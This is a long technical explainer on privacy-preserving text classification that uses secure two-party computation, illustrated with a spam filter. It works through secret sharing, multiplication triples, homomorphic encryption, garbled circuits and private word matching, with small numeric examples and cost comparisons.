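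Stopping early is useful when the label feeds into another calculation. A school might want an alert only if a classifier flags five of a student's messages in a week. The protocol could keep each label in shares, add the labels without revealing them, and disclose only whether the total has reached five. If only one message were flagged, neither the school nor the software company would learn of it.

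### How far to trust each party

All the proofs so far assume honest-but-curious parties, which follow the protocol but study everything they receive. Lindell calls this a "very weak adversary model", since it excludes even a party that draws its random numbers dishonestly. In his example, one party holds two secret bits and the other may fetch one without revealing which. If the second party prepares its request dishonestly, it gets both bits, and the first party cannot tell.

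Still, the weak model protects against much of the harm described earlier. If a provider runs the protocol as written, its logs and backups hold random-looking numbers, so a thief, a nosy employee or someone making a records request will not find the text there. Lindell similarly says that the model can suffice for parties that essentially trust each other and want no record of their input elsewhere. Much current work also assumes this model. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Secure Two-Party Protocols for a Class of Functions* (2025) considers an attacker who controls at most one of the two parties and follows the rules.

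A malicious party may do anything, so the comparison with the outsider has to allow for two kinds of cheating. The party may give the outsider a false input, which no protocol can prevent. It may also take its own output and stop before the other party gets one. Two-party protocols can't prevent this in general, but it does no harm when only one party is due an output. A covert party, which falls between the two models, cheats only if it thinks it will get away with it. Protocols for this case guarantee a minimum chance of catching it, which may be enough to deter a company with a reputation to lose.

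A system can keep inputs secret from malicious parties without guaranteeing correct results. Gupta and colleagues' system hides each side's input even from a party that breaks the rules, but a client could still make the topic classifier return the least likely topic instead of the most likely one. They suggest that this could count as a feature, since it lets people quietly opt out of topic extraction.

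Adding a third party often makes a protocol faster, but it adds the assumption that certain parties won't collude. If the client splits its message among three companies' servers so that any two can reconstruct it, the message stays private only if no two of them pool their shares. A trusted initializer raises the same concern, although it never sees any data. In Reich and colleagues' protocol, it supplies the random numbers that hide the client's words. If it told the provider that 412,300 was the random number hiding the word sent as 282,716, the provider could add the two numbers and recover "clinic". The client and provider can do the initializer's work themselves, but security then also depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve.

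The simulation test described so far covers one run of a protocol in isolation, but a real service handles thousands of runs at once. Universal composability is a stricter version in which the surrounding system chooses the inputs, sees the outputs and still cannot tell the real protocol from the outsider. A protocol that passes stays secure when it runs alongside other protocols and copies of itself. Reich and colleagues and Resende and colleagues both prove their classifiers secure in this sense for honest-but-curious parties.

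### A specification for an SMS spam filter

The specification below is for a filter that warns the client about spam. The sizes are illustrative, and a designer can replace any line.

| Decision | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Client's secret | Up to 80 word codes | An SMS has 160 characters, and 81 words would need at least 161 |
| Provider's secret | 700 word codes, their weights and the intercept | Spammers could exploit them |
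| Output | One bit: spam or not spam | A score would reveal more about the weights |
| Who receives it | The client only | The provider doesn't need it |
| Public | Kind of model, threshold, hash function, word-splitting rules, both list sizes, code length | The client's device needs them |
| Code length | 24 bits | An unlisted word matches the lexicon by accident about once in 24,000 |
| Message padding | Always 80 codes; reserved codes that no word can have fill the spare places | Length hints at the label |
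| Lexicon padding | Always 700 entries; the fake ones have weight 0 | Hides changes in the lexicon's size |
| Provider's conduct | Honest-but-curious | The main worries are logs, staff and break-ins |
| Client's conduct | Possibly malicious | A spammer can run a modified app |
| Third party | None, or an initializer independent of the provider | It could help the provider unmask the words |
| Many runs at once | Universally composable | Messages arrive together |
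| Limit | 200 labels a day per client | Each label gives away a little of the model |
| Not protected | Who asks for a label, and when; the messages in the training set | These need other measures |

Padding adds the most data. By Resende and colleagues' formula, a nine-word message would take about 95 kilobytes without padding and 670 if padded to 80 words. Offering two sizes, 16 and 80 words, would use less data. Most messages would then take about 150 kilobytes, and the provider would learn only whether a message has more than 16 words.

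The line on the client's conduct is the hardest to meet. Resende and colleagues' protocol assumes that both sides follow the rules, so a provider that expects spammers among its clients needs a stronger one. The provider's line also assumes that the app, which the provider usually writes, doesn't leak the text. Having the app copy the text would be easier for a cheating provider than attacking the cryptography, so the client's protection depends on someone independent being able to inspect the app.

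## Computing on values that neither party can read

The spam filter specified above has to compare codes, add weights and test the sign of the total without revealing the codes, the weights or the total. Cryptographers use secret sharing, homomorphic encryption and garbled circuits for this. Examples with small numbers can show how each technique works and why a filter usually needs more than one.

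### Splitting numbers into shares

In the earlier example, the client hid the code for "clinic" by subtracting a random number and sending the provider the difference. The random number and the difference are additive shares of the code. Adding them and wrapping around at an agreed modulus recovers the code.

With a modulus of 16, the numbers run from 0 to 15 and then start again at 0, like the hours on a clock. To split the number 5, the client draws a random share, say 11, and sends the provider 10, because 11 + 10 = 21 and 21 − 16 = 5. The provider can't work out the secret from the 10, because the client's share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 15, and each would give a different secret. For example, a share of 6 would make the secret 0, and a share of 7 would make it 1. The provider splits its own number, 3, in the same way, keeping 5 and sending the client 14.

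To add the two secrets, each party adds the shares it holds. The client gets 11 + 14 = 25, which wraps to 9, and the provider gets 10 + 5 = 15. Together 9 and 15 make 24, which wraps to 8, the right answer. To multiply a secret by a number that both parties know, each party multiplies its own share by that number. Doubling the shares of 5 gives 6 and 4 after wrapping, which are shares of 10. Neither operation requires the parties to exchange messages, even if they are adding ten thousand shared numbers.

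Weights such as 1.5 and −1.5 must first be converted to whole numbers. Resende and colleagues multiply each weight by a power of two, drop any remaining fraction, and represent negative numbers with values at the top of the range. With a modulus of 16 and a factor of 2, the weight 1.5 becomes 3 and −1.5 becomes 13. The modulus must be large enough for the true totals to fit within the range. Many systems use 2⁶⁴ because ordinary processors already do integer arithmetic with that modulus.

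Multiplying two secrets is harder. If each party multiplies its own shares, the client gets 11 × 14 = 154, which wraps to 10, and the provider gets 10 × 5 = 50, which wraps to 2. These add up to 12, but the correct product is 5 × 3 = 15. The sum leaves out the client's 11 times the provider's 5 and the provider's 10 times the client's 14, which neither party can compute alone.

### Multiplying with a triple

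The cryptographer Donald Beaver published the standard solution in the early 1990s. Before the actual values exist, someone prepares a multiplication triple (two random numbers, a and b, and their product, c) and splits each number into shares so that neither party knows any of the three. Here a = 9, b = 6 and c = 6, since 9 × 6 = 54, which wraps to 6.

| Value | Client's share | Provider's share |
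|---|---|---|
| x = 5 | 11 | 10 |
| y = 3 | 14 | 5 |
| a = 9 | 2 | 7 |
| b = 6 | 13 | 9 |
| c = 6 | 4 | 2 |
| d = x − a = 12 | 9 | 3 |
| e = y − b = 13 | 1 | 12 |
| x × y = 15 | 6 | 9 |

Each party first subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y, which gives the rows for d and e. The parties then open d and e, meaning that they send each other those shares and add them up, so both now know 12 and 13. The rest follows from

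x × y = (d + a) × (e + b) = d × e + d × b + e × a + c

Since d and e are public, every term is a public number, a shared number multiplied by a public one, or the share of c. The provider computes 12 × 9 + 13 × 7 + 2 = 201, which wraps to 9. The client does the same with its own shares and adds d × e, which only one side may do. It gets 342, which wraps to 6. The shares 9 and 6 add up to 15.

Opening d = 12 doesn't reveal x, because a was random and neither party knows it. If x were 0, a would have been 4, and if x were 7, a would have been 11. Every x fits with exactly one a, and all values of a were equally likely.

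That argument fails if the parties use the same triple again to multiply another secret, 7. They open 7 − 9, which wraps to 14, and anyone can subtract the earlier 12 to learn that the second secret is 2 more than the first. The leak is worse for a feature vector, whose entries are all 0 or 1, because a difference of 1 reveals both entries. The textbook *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2018) compares the mask a to a one-time pad, a key that is perfectly safe if it is used only once.

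Large models use triples of whole matrices. Multiplying two 128-by-128 matrices takes about 2.1 million multiplications, and using a separate triple for each would mean opening about 4.2 million numbers. The matrix version that Resende and colleagues describe opens one difference for each entry of the two matrices, 32,768 in all.

### Where the triples come from

Someone has to make the triple without letting either party learn a, b or c. In the systems of Resende and colleagues and of Reich and colleagues, the trusted initializer does this. It picks a and b at random, multiplies them to get c, and sends each party its shares, possibly long before the client has written the message. It then takes no further part. This method requires little computation, and as long as the initializer helps neither party, no amount of computing power would let the provider recover the hidden values.

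Without an initializer, the parties can use oblivious transfer, the exchange in Lindell's example. A receiver gets one of a sender's two secrets and learns nothing about the other, and the sender doesn't learn which one the receiver got. In a simple version, the receiver sends two public keys, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, but has the private key for only one. The sender encrypts one secret with each key and sends both encrypted secrets. The receiver can decrypt only one, and the sender can't tell which because the two keys look alike. A dishonest receiver can learn both secrets by making private keys for both public keys.

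*Private Vulnerability Testing for User Oversharing* (2026) shows how to build a triple of single bits this way. Suppose the client's share of a is 1 and the provider's share of b is 1. The parties need shares of the product of these two bits, which is one of the cross terms. The client draws a random bit, say 0, and offers the provider a choice between that bit (0) and that bit plus the client's share of a (1). The provider takes the first if its share of b is 0 and the second if it is 1, so here it gets 1. The client's 0 and the provider's 1 are now shares of the product, 1. A second transfer in the opposite direction gives them shares of the other cross term.

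For larger numbers, the parties repeat this for every binary digit, so a 32-bit triple takes 64 transfers. That would be very slow if each transfer needed public keys. The textbook credits Ishai and colleagues with making it practical in 2003. In their method, a small, fixed number of public-key transfers seeds a very large batch, and each further transfer takes two or three hash computations. *Interflow* (2026), on private AI for small devices, reports three hash computations per party for each one-bit triple.

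Generating a 32-bit triple with the 2003 method still takes roughly one to two kilobytes of traffic, whereas the multiplication that uses it needs only 16 bytes. Newer methods send much less by having each party locally expand a short key into matching shares. *Client-Aided Secure Two-Party Computation of Dynamic Controllers* (2025) calls this the most promising way to reduce communication in its application, industrial control, but leaves efficient constructions to future work.

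The parties can also do this work early, because triples don't depend on the message. *CryptDough* (2026), a system for analysing shared data, can make triples as they are needed, which takes a lot of work, or draw on a stored supply. A phone might build up a supply overnight on Wi-Fi. A million triples of 64-bit numbers would take up 24 megabytes. Researchers call the early part the offline phase and the rest the online phase. Some papers, such as *ORQ* (2025), which describes another system for private data analysis, measure the two separately. A published time that covers only the online phase may leave out most of the work.

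### Adding up encrypted weights

With additively homomorphic encryption, anyone can combine an encryption of 12 and an encryption of 21 into an encryption of 33 without being able to read any of the three numbers. They can also multiply an encrypted number by a number they know.

Gupta and colleagues use this for spam filtering. Their method can be applied to the invented spam model after multiplying its weights by ten to get whole numbers. The provider encrypts every weight and the intercept, keeps the private key, and sends the encrypted list to the client once. For the prize message, the client's device combines the encrypted weights for "free", "prize", "claim" and "lunch" with the encrypted intercept. The result is an encryption of 12 + 21 + 14 − 15 − 25 = 7, which the client can't read.

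The provider could decrypt the score, but it would then learn too much about the message. So the client first adds a random mask. If the score is 7 and the mask is 58, the provider decrypts 65. Neither party can work out the score from its own number. A garbled circuit then removes the mask and tests the sign of the score.

The mask has to come from a range far wider than the scores. If masks ran only from 0 to 100, a decrypted −50 would reveal that the score was negative. The design also hides only the weights of a secret lexicon, not its word list, because the client's device must know which encrypted weight belongs to which word. Hiding the list requires matching words under encryption first.

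Encrypted numbers are much larger than ordinary ones. Gupta and colleagues replaced an older encryption scheme with one that cut the time to decrypt a ciphertext (an encrypted value) from 0.7 milliseconds to 31 microseconds, but increased its size from 256 bytes to 16 kilobytes. They made up for the larger size by packing many numbers into each ciphertext. For example, 12 and 21 fit into 12,021, and 14 and 18 into 14,018. Adding the two packed numbers gives 26,039, which contains both sums, 26 and 39. Each original number needs enough space that its sum doesn't spill into the next one.

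Gupta and colleagues used an encryption scheme in which one ciphertext had room for 1,024 numbers, but the usual way of packing put only the two numbers for a single word into each. They let words share a ciphertext and shifted the wanted numbers into place by multiplication, much as multiplying 12,021 by 1,000 moves both the 12 and the 021 three places to the left. For a model with five million words and other features, this reduced the encrypted size from 76.3 gigabytes to 183.5 megabytes. The client had to do more work, since a shift and addition took 70 microseconds, compared with 3 for a plain addition.

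### Doing the whole computation under encryption

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a provider both add and multiply encrypted numbers, which in principle is enough to compute anything. The client encrypts its message, the provider classifies the encrypted message on its own, and the client decrypts the resulting label. The difficulty is noise, a small random error that these schemes add to every ciphertext to keep it secure.

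A toy scheme, much too weak for real use, shows the problem. The secret key is 101. To encrypt a bit, the client adds a small even random number (the noise) and a random multiple of 101. The bit 1 might become 1 + 6 + 707 = 714, or 1 + 8 + 505 = 514. To decrypt, the client divides by 101 and checks the remainder, which is odd for a 1 and even for a 0. The remainders here are 7 and 9, so both numbers decrypt to 1.

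Multiplying the ciphertexts gives 366,996, which leaves a remainder of 63. This is odd, so it decrypts to 1, the correct answer for 1 × 1. But 63 is much larger than the original remainders, 7 and 9. Multiplying by 514 again would give a remainder of 63 × 9 = 567, but this is more than 101, so it wraps to 62. Because 62 is even, the client decrypts a 0 where the answer should be 1.

Real schemes use far larger numbers, but the noise still grows slowly with additions and quickly with multiplications. This limits the length of the longest chain of successive multiplications, called the multiplicative depth, but not the number of multiplications that can run in parallel.

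Bootstrapping gets past this limit. The client gives the provider an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the provider uses it to run the decryption procedure under encryption. The value stays encrypted throughout and ends up in a new ciphertext whose only noise comes from that procedure, so the calculation can continue. Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust*, put the time for one bootstrapping at several milliseconds at best, whereas a single step of secret sharing or a garbled circuit takes nanoseconds or microseconds of processor time. Overall, they estimate that fully homomorphic encryption needs at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much computation as these methods.

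Comparisons are especially difficult because a scheme that can only add and multiply cannot directly test whether a number is positive. Neural networks constantly need this test, for instance in the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. *Optimized Layerwise Approximation for Efficient Private Inference on Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) describes an earlier system that replaced each ReLU with a polynomial of degree 6,075. Evaluating this polynomial takes at least 13 multiplications in a row, and therefore a lot of bootstrapping. The paper's own method chooses a different polynomial for each layer of the network, to avoid computing with more precision than a layer needs.

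Surveys from 2026 differ on how capable the technique is. In January, Pindado, Spendlhofer and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK of Private Deep Neural Network Inference with Approximate Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that running time and memory limit it to severely reduced models. In May, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) counted in *SoK* 20 software frameworks that had run language models, the largest of which had 8 billion parameters. They still estimated that encrypted computation is about 10,000 times slower than ordinary computation, so a task that takes a tenth of a second would take about 17 minutes.

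### Locking a truth table

With garbled circuits, which Andrew Yao introduced in the 1980s, the parties write the function as a circuit of gates instead of doing arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Each gate takes two bits and outputs one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1.

Suppose the provider and the client each have one secret bit, and the client should learn the AND of the two. The provider picks two random labels for each wire, one for 0 and one for 1. Its input wire gets 52 for 0 and 17 for 1, the client's gets 38 and 84, and the output wire gets 61 and 29. For each row of the truth table, the provider encrypts the correct output label with the two input labels. In this toy example, it does so by adding all three numbers and keeping the last two digits.

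| Provider's bit | Client's bit | Output bit | Output label | Locked entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (label 52) | 0 (label 38) | 0 | 61 | 51 |
| 0 (label 52) | 1 (label 84) | 0 | 61 | 97 |
| 1 (label 17) | 0 (label 38) | 0 | 61 | 16 |
| 1 (label 17) | 1 (label 84) | 1 | 29 | 30 |

The provider sends only the four locked entries of the table, in shuffled order. If its bit is 1, it also sends the label 17, but the client cannot tell which bit that label stands for.

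The client's bit is 1, so the client needs label 84. Asking for it would reveal the bit, and receiving both 38 and 84 would let the client unlock a second entry and work out the provider's bit. Oblivious transfer lets the client take one of the two labels without learning the other, and without the provider learning which one it took. With 17 and 84 the client unlocks one entry, 30 − 17 − 84 = −71, which wraps to 29. Each label carries a random pointer to a row, so the client knows which entry to try. In a longer circuit, 29 becomes an input label for the next gate, and the client never learns which bit it stands for. The provider reveals which bit each label stands for only at the final output, where in this example 61 means 0 and 29 means 1.

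Real systems lock the entries with a cipher or a hash function, because plain addition would let the client solve for the missing labels. The provider also has to garble the circuit again for each message. If the client ran the same garbled circuit on two different messages, it would get both labels for some wires and could unlock entries it shouldn't.

Garbling now takes much less time and traffic. In 2004 the early system Fairplay took over 7 seconds for a circuit of 4,383 gates, and modern software handles millions of gates per second. Part of the gain comes from XOR gates, which output 1 when their inputs differ and now need no encryption or traffic. *Think Locally Before Computing Jointly* (2026) explains that the two labels on every wire differ by the same secret offset, so the client can compute an XOR gate by combining the labels it holds. An AND gate still needs 32 bytes of traffic,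 half of what the original method would take with labels of the same length.

### What each tool costs

| | Rounds of messages | Data sent | Computation | Long sums | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive sharing with triples | One for each multiplication in the longest chain | Two numbers per party per multiplication, plus the triples | Light, apart from making the triples | Very good | Several rounds each |
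| Additively homomorphic encryption | One trip each way | Few but large ciphertexts | Moderate | Good if one side knows the numbers being multiplied | Needs another tool |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | One trip each way | Keys, encrypted input and encrypted output | Very heavy | Good | Poor |
| Garbled circuits | A small fixed number | 32 bytes per AND gate | Moderate | Poor | Good |

Comparisons take several rounds on shares because neither share shows the sign of the secret. For example, with a modulus of 16, where 8 to 15 stand for negative numbers, the shares 6 and 7 both look positive but add up to 13, which stands for −3. To find the sign, the parties have to add the shares digit by digit and keep track of the carries. According to *Sharing The Secret* (2026), the number of rounds is proportional to the logarithm of the number's length, so 64-bit numbers take about six.

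Garbled circuits have the opposite weakness, because they need much more data for a multiplication than for a comparison. Gupta and colleagues estimate that one 32-bit multiplication takes about 2,000 gates, or 64 kilobytes at 32 bytes per gate, while the same multiplication with a precomputed triple takes 16 bytes. One comparison in their system took only 2.5 kilobytes.

De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 25 protocols on the same machines, and the results fit this pattern. Among protocols for honest-but-curious parties, garbled circuits were fastest for 1,024 comparisons but sent a very large amount of data. For a sum of 65,536 products, a sharing protocol was fastest and sent the least data. That protocol spreads the data over three computers, no two of which may collude, so its task was easier than that of a protocol between a client and a provider. For matrix multiplication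 under the strictest security setting, the fastest protocol was one designed to make triples efficiently.

### Why a slow connection changes the choice

A connection can be slow because each message takes a long time to arrive or because it carries little data per second, and different tools suit each case. Suppose a phone's connection has a round-trip delay of 50 milliseconds. A neural network with 100 layers, each ending in a comparison on shares, needs about 700 rounds of communication, so the phone spends 35 seconds just waiting. Between two machines in one data centre, with a delay of 0.1 milliseconds, the wait is less than a tenth of a second.

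Garbled circuits avoid the waiting but require sending much more data. A million 32-bit multiplications would take 64 gigabytes, or about seven hours on that phone. With secret shares, the same multiplications take 16 megabytes and about 6 seconds, plus perhaps ten minutes beforehand to make the triples by the 2003 method.

Liu and colleagues tested garbled circuits and secret sharing on two servers connected by a very fast link. Software that gathered data into large batches sped up garbled circuits but made secret sharing slower than it had been over ordinary networking, because each party kept waiting for small replies. After the researchers rewrote the software to send each piece immediately and made some other changes, secret sharing ran about ten times faster than the original version.

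Limited bandwidth can even reverse which method is faster at comparisons. When De Viti and colleagues restricted the bandwidth between their machines, a secret-sharing protocol that also guards against cheating became faster than garbled circuits. Their slowest link carried a gigabit per second, much more than most phones get, but the machines were in one cluster with hardly any delay between them. The longer delay on a phone would put secret sharing at a disadvantage, so the result doesn't settle which method is better on phones.

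Fully homomorphic encryption suits a poor connection in principle, because the provider computes alone, but it saves communication only when the computation is large. *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (2025) measured a very small model with three inputs. The homomorphic version sent about 40 times as much data as the garbled circuit, which took seven rounds. Homomorphic keys and ciphertexts are large even when they carry little data, which presumably explains the difference.

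### Mixing the tools

A spam score is a long sum followed by one comparison, so no single tool suits both steps. Gupta and colleagues use homomorphic encryption for the sum and a garbled circuit for the comparison. The ABY framework switches numbers between three forms. De Viti and colleagues report that it multiplies on additive shares, compares in garbled circuits, and uses shared bits to select between values.

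Switching also takes work, so it is worthwhile only when it takes less work than finishing the job in the original form. One method prepares a random number in advance, shared both as a whole number and as separate binary digits. Suppose the hidden score is 13, standing for −3, and the random number is 6. The parties reveal the difference, 7, to each other, but learn nothing about the score because the 6 was random. They then use a small circuit on bits to add 7 to the shared digits of 6. The result is 13, or 1101 in binary, and its first digit is 1, so the score is negative.

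A filter also has to convert in the other direction, from shared bits to larger shared numbers. Checking whether two codes are equal operates on bits, so it produces a feature vector of shared bits, while the weights are shared as larger numbers. If the two shares of a bit are s and t, the bit equals s + t − 2 × s × t, so two shares of 1 give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The parties treat s and t as secret numbers and compute this formula with one triple for each entry in the lexicon.

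## Turning a message into features without revealing its words

When the lexicon is public, the client can do this step alone. It checks the message for each listed word, records the results as a feature vector and splits the vector into shares. The weights are then the only part of the model that has to stay secret. Resende and colleagues point out that several earlier protected classifiers, including some for Naive Bayes, assumed a public lexicon.

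A provider could also hide its real list inside a much longer public one. Suppose it published all 123,482 words and word pairs from the hate-speech tweets and gave most of them a secret weight of zero. The client couldn't tell which entries mattered. To multiply the client's vector by the secret weights, the two parties would exchange about 2 megabytes per message, with each sending 8 bytes per entry. But publishing the list would also reveal any surnames and street names in it.

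Publishing the short list itself reveals even more. A spammer who sees "prize" and "gift card" on it can write "pr1ze" without knowing any of the weights. If the provider keeps the list secret, neither side can build the feature vector alone, because the client has the message's words and the provider has the list. Secure feature extraction lets them compute the vector together in shares, with a hidden 1 or 0 for each word or phrase on the list.

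As far as Reich and colleagues know, Costantino, La Marra and colleagues (2017) made the first attempt at this for text in *Privacy-Preserving Text Mining as a Service*. They used homomorphic encryption to find terrorists' accounts by classifying tweets, and to find devices infected by bots by classifying outgoing e-mail. This is the 19-minute system mentioned earlier, whose model had 19 features. Classifying an e-mail took 76 minutes with 17 features.

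Costantino and colleagues say their design discloses no sensitive information to any party, including the one that runs the analysis. Reich and colleagues object that the provider learns which of its listed words occur in the tweet. The two groups may disagree only about what counts as sensitive. Still, with 19 features the provider can learn up to 19 bits about a tweet when it needs only one, and the words on a terrorism list are probably the ones a client would most want to hide.

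### Testing whether two hidden words match

Reich and colleagues build the whole vector from one operation, which tests whether two hidden codes are equal. Each party hashes its words into codes of the same length, as in the earlier example, then splits each bit of the codes into additive shares. The shares are added modulo 2, so the only values are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0.

For a message code x and a lexicon code y, the parties compute for each position i

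rᵢ = xᵢ + yᵢ + 1 (modulo 2)

For each pair of bits, r is 1 if the two bits agree and 0 if they differ. Computing r needs only addition, so the parties do it on their own shares without sending anything. They then multiply all the r's together. The product is 1 only if every pair of bits agrees, because a single 0 makes the product 0.

Suppose the message is "free lunch", with the 3-bit codes 101 for "free" and 011 for "lunch". The lexicon has two entries, "free" (101) and "prize" (111). The next table shows the test of the message's "free" against the lexicon's "free".

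| Value | Secret | Client's share | Provider's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message code for "free" | 101 | 110 | 011 |
| Lexicon code for "free" | 101 | 111 | 010 |
| Agreement bits r | 111 | 110 | 001 |
| First r × second r | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| That product × third r | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To compute the third row, each party adds its own two shares. The client also flips its bits, which adds the 1 in the formula. The last two rows each use up one multiplication triple of single bits. At the end the client holds 0 and the provider holds 1, and neither can tell from its own bit whether the words matched.

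The parties run the same test on every combination of a message word and a lexicon entry.

| Message word | Lexicon entry | Agreement bits | Result | Client's share | Provider's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| free (101) | free (101) | 111 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| lunch (011) | free (101) | 001 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| free (101) | prize (111) | 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| lunch (011) | prize (111) | 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

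Finally, each party adds up its shares for each lexicon entry. For "free", the client gets 0 + 1 = 1 and the provider gets 1 + 1 = 0, which are shares of 1. For "prize", both get 1, and these are shares of 0. The feature vector is (1, 0), and it exists only in this split form.

A longer code needs more multiplications, but many of them can run at the same time. With 14 bits, the parties multiply seven pairs at once, then pair up and multiply the results until one bit remains, which takes four rounds instead of thirteen. Reich (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving Text Classification with Secure Multiparty Computation*, describes a program that does this by halving the list and multiplying the halves pair by pair. The word tests can also all run at once, so a longer message adds data but no rounds. Including the sharing of the codes, Resende and colleagues count five rounds at 14 bits, whatever the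 size of the message or the lexicon.

### How much data the tests take

In each multiplication the parties open two masked bits, and each party sends its share of both, which makes 4 bits. For m message words, n lexicon entries and l-bit codes, the tests take, as stated earlier,

4 × m × n × (l − 1) bits

and sharing the codes beforehand takes another l × (m + n). The published formula allows only m + n bits for that sharing, one per word, but every bit of a code has to be shared. The correction is small, less than a kilobyte for a short message.

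Resende and colleagues used 14-bit codes. Comparing an 8-word message with a 369-entry lexicon takes 2,952 tests, or about 19 kilobytes. Their largest case, 160 words and 5,200 entries, takes 832,000 tests and about 5.4 megabytes. Text messages are unlikely to be that long, since 160 words is twice the length of the longest message in their collection.

These figures don't include the triples. The larger case uses 10.8 million of them, and if the trusted initializer sends each party its three bits per triple, each party receives about 4 additional megabytes before the message arrives.

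The same protocol can run at very different speeds. Reich and colleagues' first program, written in Java, took 6.6 seconds to extract 500 single-word features from a tweet. Their Rust version took 9.2 seconds, although Rust is normally faster. Reich traces the slowdown to sending all the multiplications through a single thread. Resende and colleagues gave each thread its own connection to a partner thread on the other machine and packed 128 one-bit shares into each number, so that one instruction processes bits from 128 tests. Their extraction took 11 milliseconds in the small case and 286 in the large one, including the conversion to larger shares that scoring requires. On the same type of machine, this was roughly 160 times faster per test than the Java program in the small case and 1,800 times faster in the large one.

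Those machines were connected by a gigabit network, where 5.4 megabytes takes about 43 milliseconds. On a phone with a 10-megabit connection it takes over four seconds. Reich and colleagues suggest switching to garbled circuits over long distances, because these need fewer rounds. But at 32 bytes per AND gate, one 14-bit test takes 416 bytes instead of 6.5, and the small case grows from 19 kilobytes to 1.2 megabytes. With a 50-millisecond delay, cutting about three rounds saves 0.15 seconds, while sending the extra data adds about 0.1 seconds at 100 megabits per second and a second at 10. The switch therefore helps only on connections with long delays but high capacity.

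Shortening the two lists works on any connection. Besides dropping filler words, Resende and colleagues' software reduces the other words to their stems, so that "likes", "liked" and "liking" all become "like". Together these steps cut the average message from 14.6 words to 8.9, which removes nearly 40% of the tests. The client's device can do both steps without any cryptography. The provider can shorten its list by choosing features carefully. Reich and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to process one tweet with all 123,482 words and word pairs in the lexicon, but less than three seconds with the best 50.

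### Words that cancel and words that collide

The final addition works modulo 2, so if two message codes match the same lexicon entry, their results of 1 and 1 sum to 0 and the word is wrongly recorded as absent. For example, "free" would be recorded as absent from the message "free free lunch".

Reich and colleagues avoid this by treating the client's input as a set, in which nothing occurs twice. Their correctness argument depends on this, so the client's software has to remove duplicate codes after hashing, because two different words can share a code. The hash function is public, and at 14 bits about a dozen words from a dictionary of 200,000 will have the same code as "prize". If the software removed only repeated words before hashing, a spammer could look up one of these words, add it to the message and make "prize" vanish from the features.

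A client running modified software can deliberately send a code twice, but it gains nothing, because it could have left the word out.

Collisions between a message word and a different lexicon entry are harder to avoid. They produce a false match, which adds the weight of a word that isn't in the message. Lexicon entries can also collide with each other. With 5,200 entries and 14-bit codes, there are about 13.5 million pairs of entries and 16,384 possible codes, so about 825 pairs should share a code. The provider can find these pairs and merge the entries, or train the model on codes instead of words so that the weights account for the overlap. It can't see clients' messages, though, so false matches with message words remain.

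Reich and colleagues used 13-bit codes for single words and 17-bit codes when they added word pairs, and report that they observed no collisions. This is hard to reconcile with their data, because their tweets contain 29,853 different words and 13 bits allow only 8,192 codes, so thousands of words must share a code. If they checked only the lexicon, the claim is plausible for 50 entries, where a random hash has an 86% chance of producing no collisions. For 500 entries, a random hash would produce about 15 colliding pairs on average, and the chance of none is below one in a million.

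Even if no two lexicon words share a code, a word outside the lexicon can still match one of its codes. With 500 distinct 13-bit codes, each unlisted word has a 6% chance of a false match, and a message of 20 unlisted words has about a 72% chance of at least one. The tweets in the timing tests averaged 21.7 words. Reich's thesis gives the same accuracy figures in a chapter on classification without encryption, so they probably don't include the effect of false matches. Many false matches would add only a small weight and leave the label unchanged, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

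Longer codes solve the problem and add little overhead for ordinary messages. The table assumes 20 unlisted words and 500 lexicon entries with distinct codes.

| Code length | Chance of at least one false match | Data for the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 13 bits | 72% | 60 kB |
| 17 bits | 7% | 80 kB |
| 24 bits | 0.06% | 115 kB |
| 40 bits | 1 in 110 million | 195 kB |

Each extra bit roughly halves the chance of a false match and adds 5 kilobytes, so there is little reason to use shorter codes here. The increase in data is more noticeable for a large lexicon. With 160 words and 5,200 entries, going from 14 to 40 bits raises the data from 5.4 to about 16 megabytes and the number of rounds from five to seven, but it reduces the chance of a false match anywhere in the message to below one in a million.

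### Sorting words into buckets

Most of the tests compare unrelated words, and sorting the codes into buckets first removes many of these tests. Reich and colleagues describe a version in which the first few bits of a hash decide which bucket a code goes into. Both parties sort their codes this way, then test the client's codes only against the provider's codes in the same bucket. If "prize" belongs in bucket 3, no test compares it with the entries in bucket 40.

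The number of codes in each bucket would reveal information about the message, because everyone knows the hash function. A provider that saw three codes in one bucket and none in the next could rule out many possible messages. Both parties therefore fill every bucket to a fixed size with dummy entries. The provider's dummies become extra features with a weight of zero, so they don't affect the score.

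The saving depends on how many dummies the buckets need. In the case with 160 message words and 5,200 entries, if the parties use 64 buckets, a client bucket contains 2.5 words on average but needs 15 places to keep the chance that any bucket overflows below one in a million. The provider can check in advance how many places its own buckets need. If 120 are enough for each, the parties run 64 × 15 × 120 = 115,200 tests instead of 832,000. The tests are also shorter, because codes in the same bucket already agree on six bits. With 40-bit codes, the data falls from 16 megabytes to about 1.9. The 2,480 dummy features then add about 80 kilobytes when the parties convert the vector for scoring.

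For 8 words and 369 entries, using buckets doesn't reduce the number of tests. With eight buckets, the client needs 7 places in each, since nearly all its words might land in the same one. If the provider needs 60 places per bucket, that makes 3,360 tests, compared with 2,952 without buckets.

Neither team used buckets in its final system, because both saw no significant difference at their sizes and did not want to risk an overflow. A client whose bucket overflows must either drop a word, which may change the label, or tell the provider, which then learns that many of the words hash to the same place. Leaving out buckets looks right for short messages. For the largest case that Resende and colleagues timed, the arithmetic suggests that buckets would bring a real saving, at least on a slower network than theirs.

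### Private set intersection with a shared result

Private set intersection (PSI) is an old problem in cryptography. Two parties each hold a secret set and find the elements the sets have in common, revealing nothing else except the sets' sizes. Companies use PSI, for example, to compare a list of people who saw an advertisement with a list of people who bought the product.

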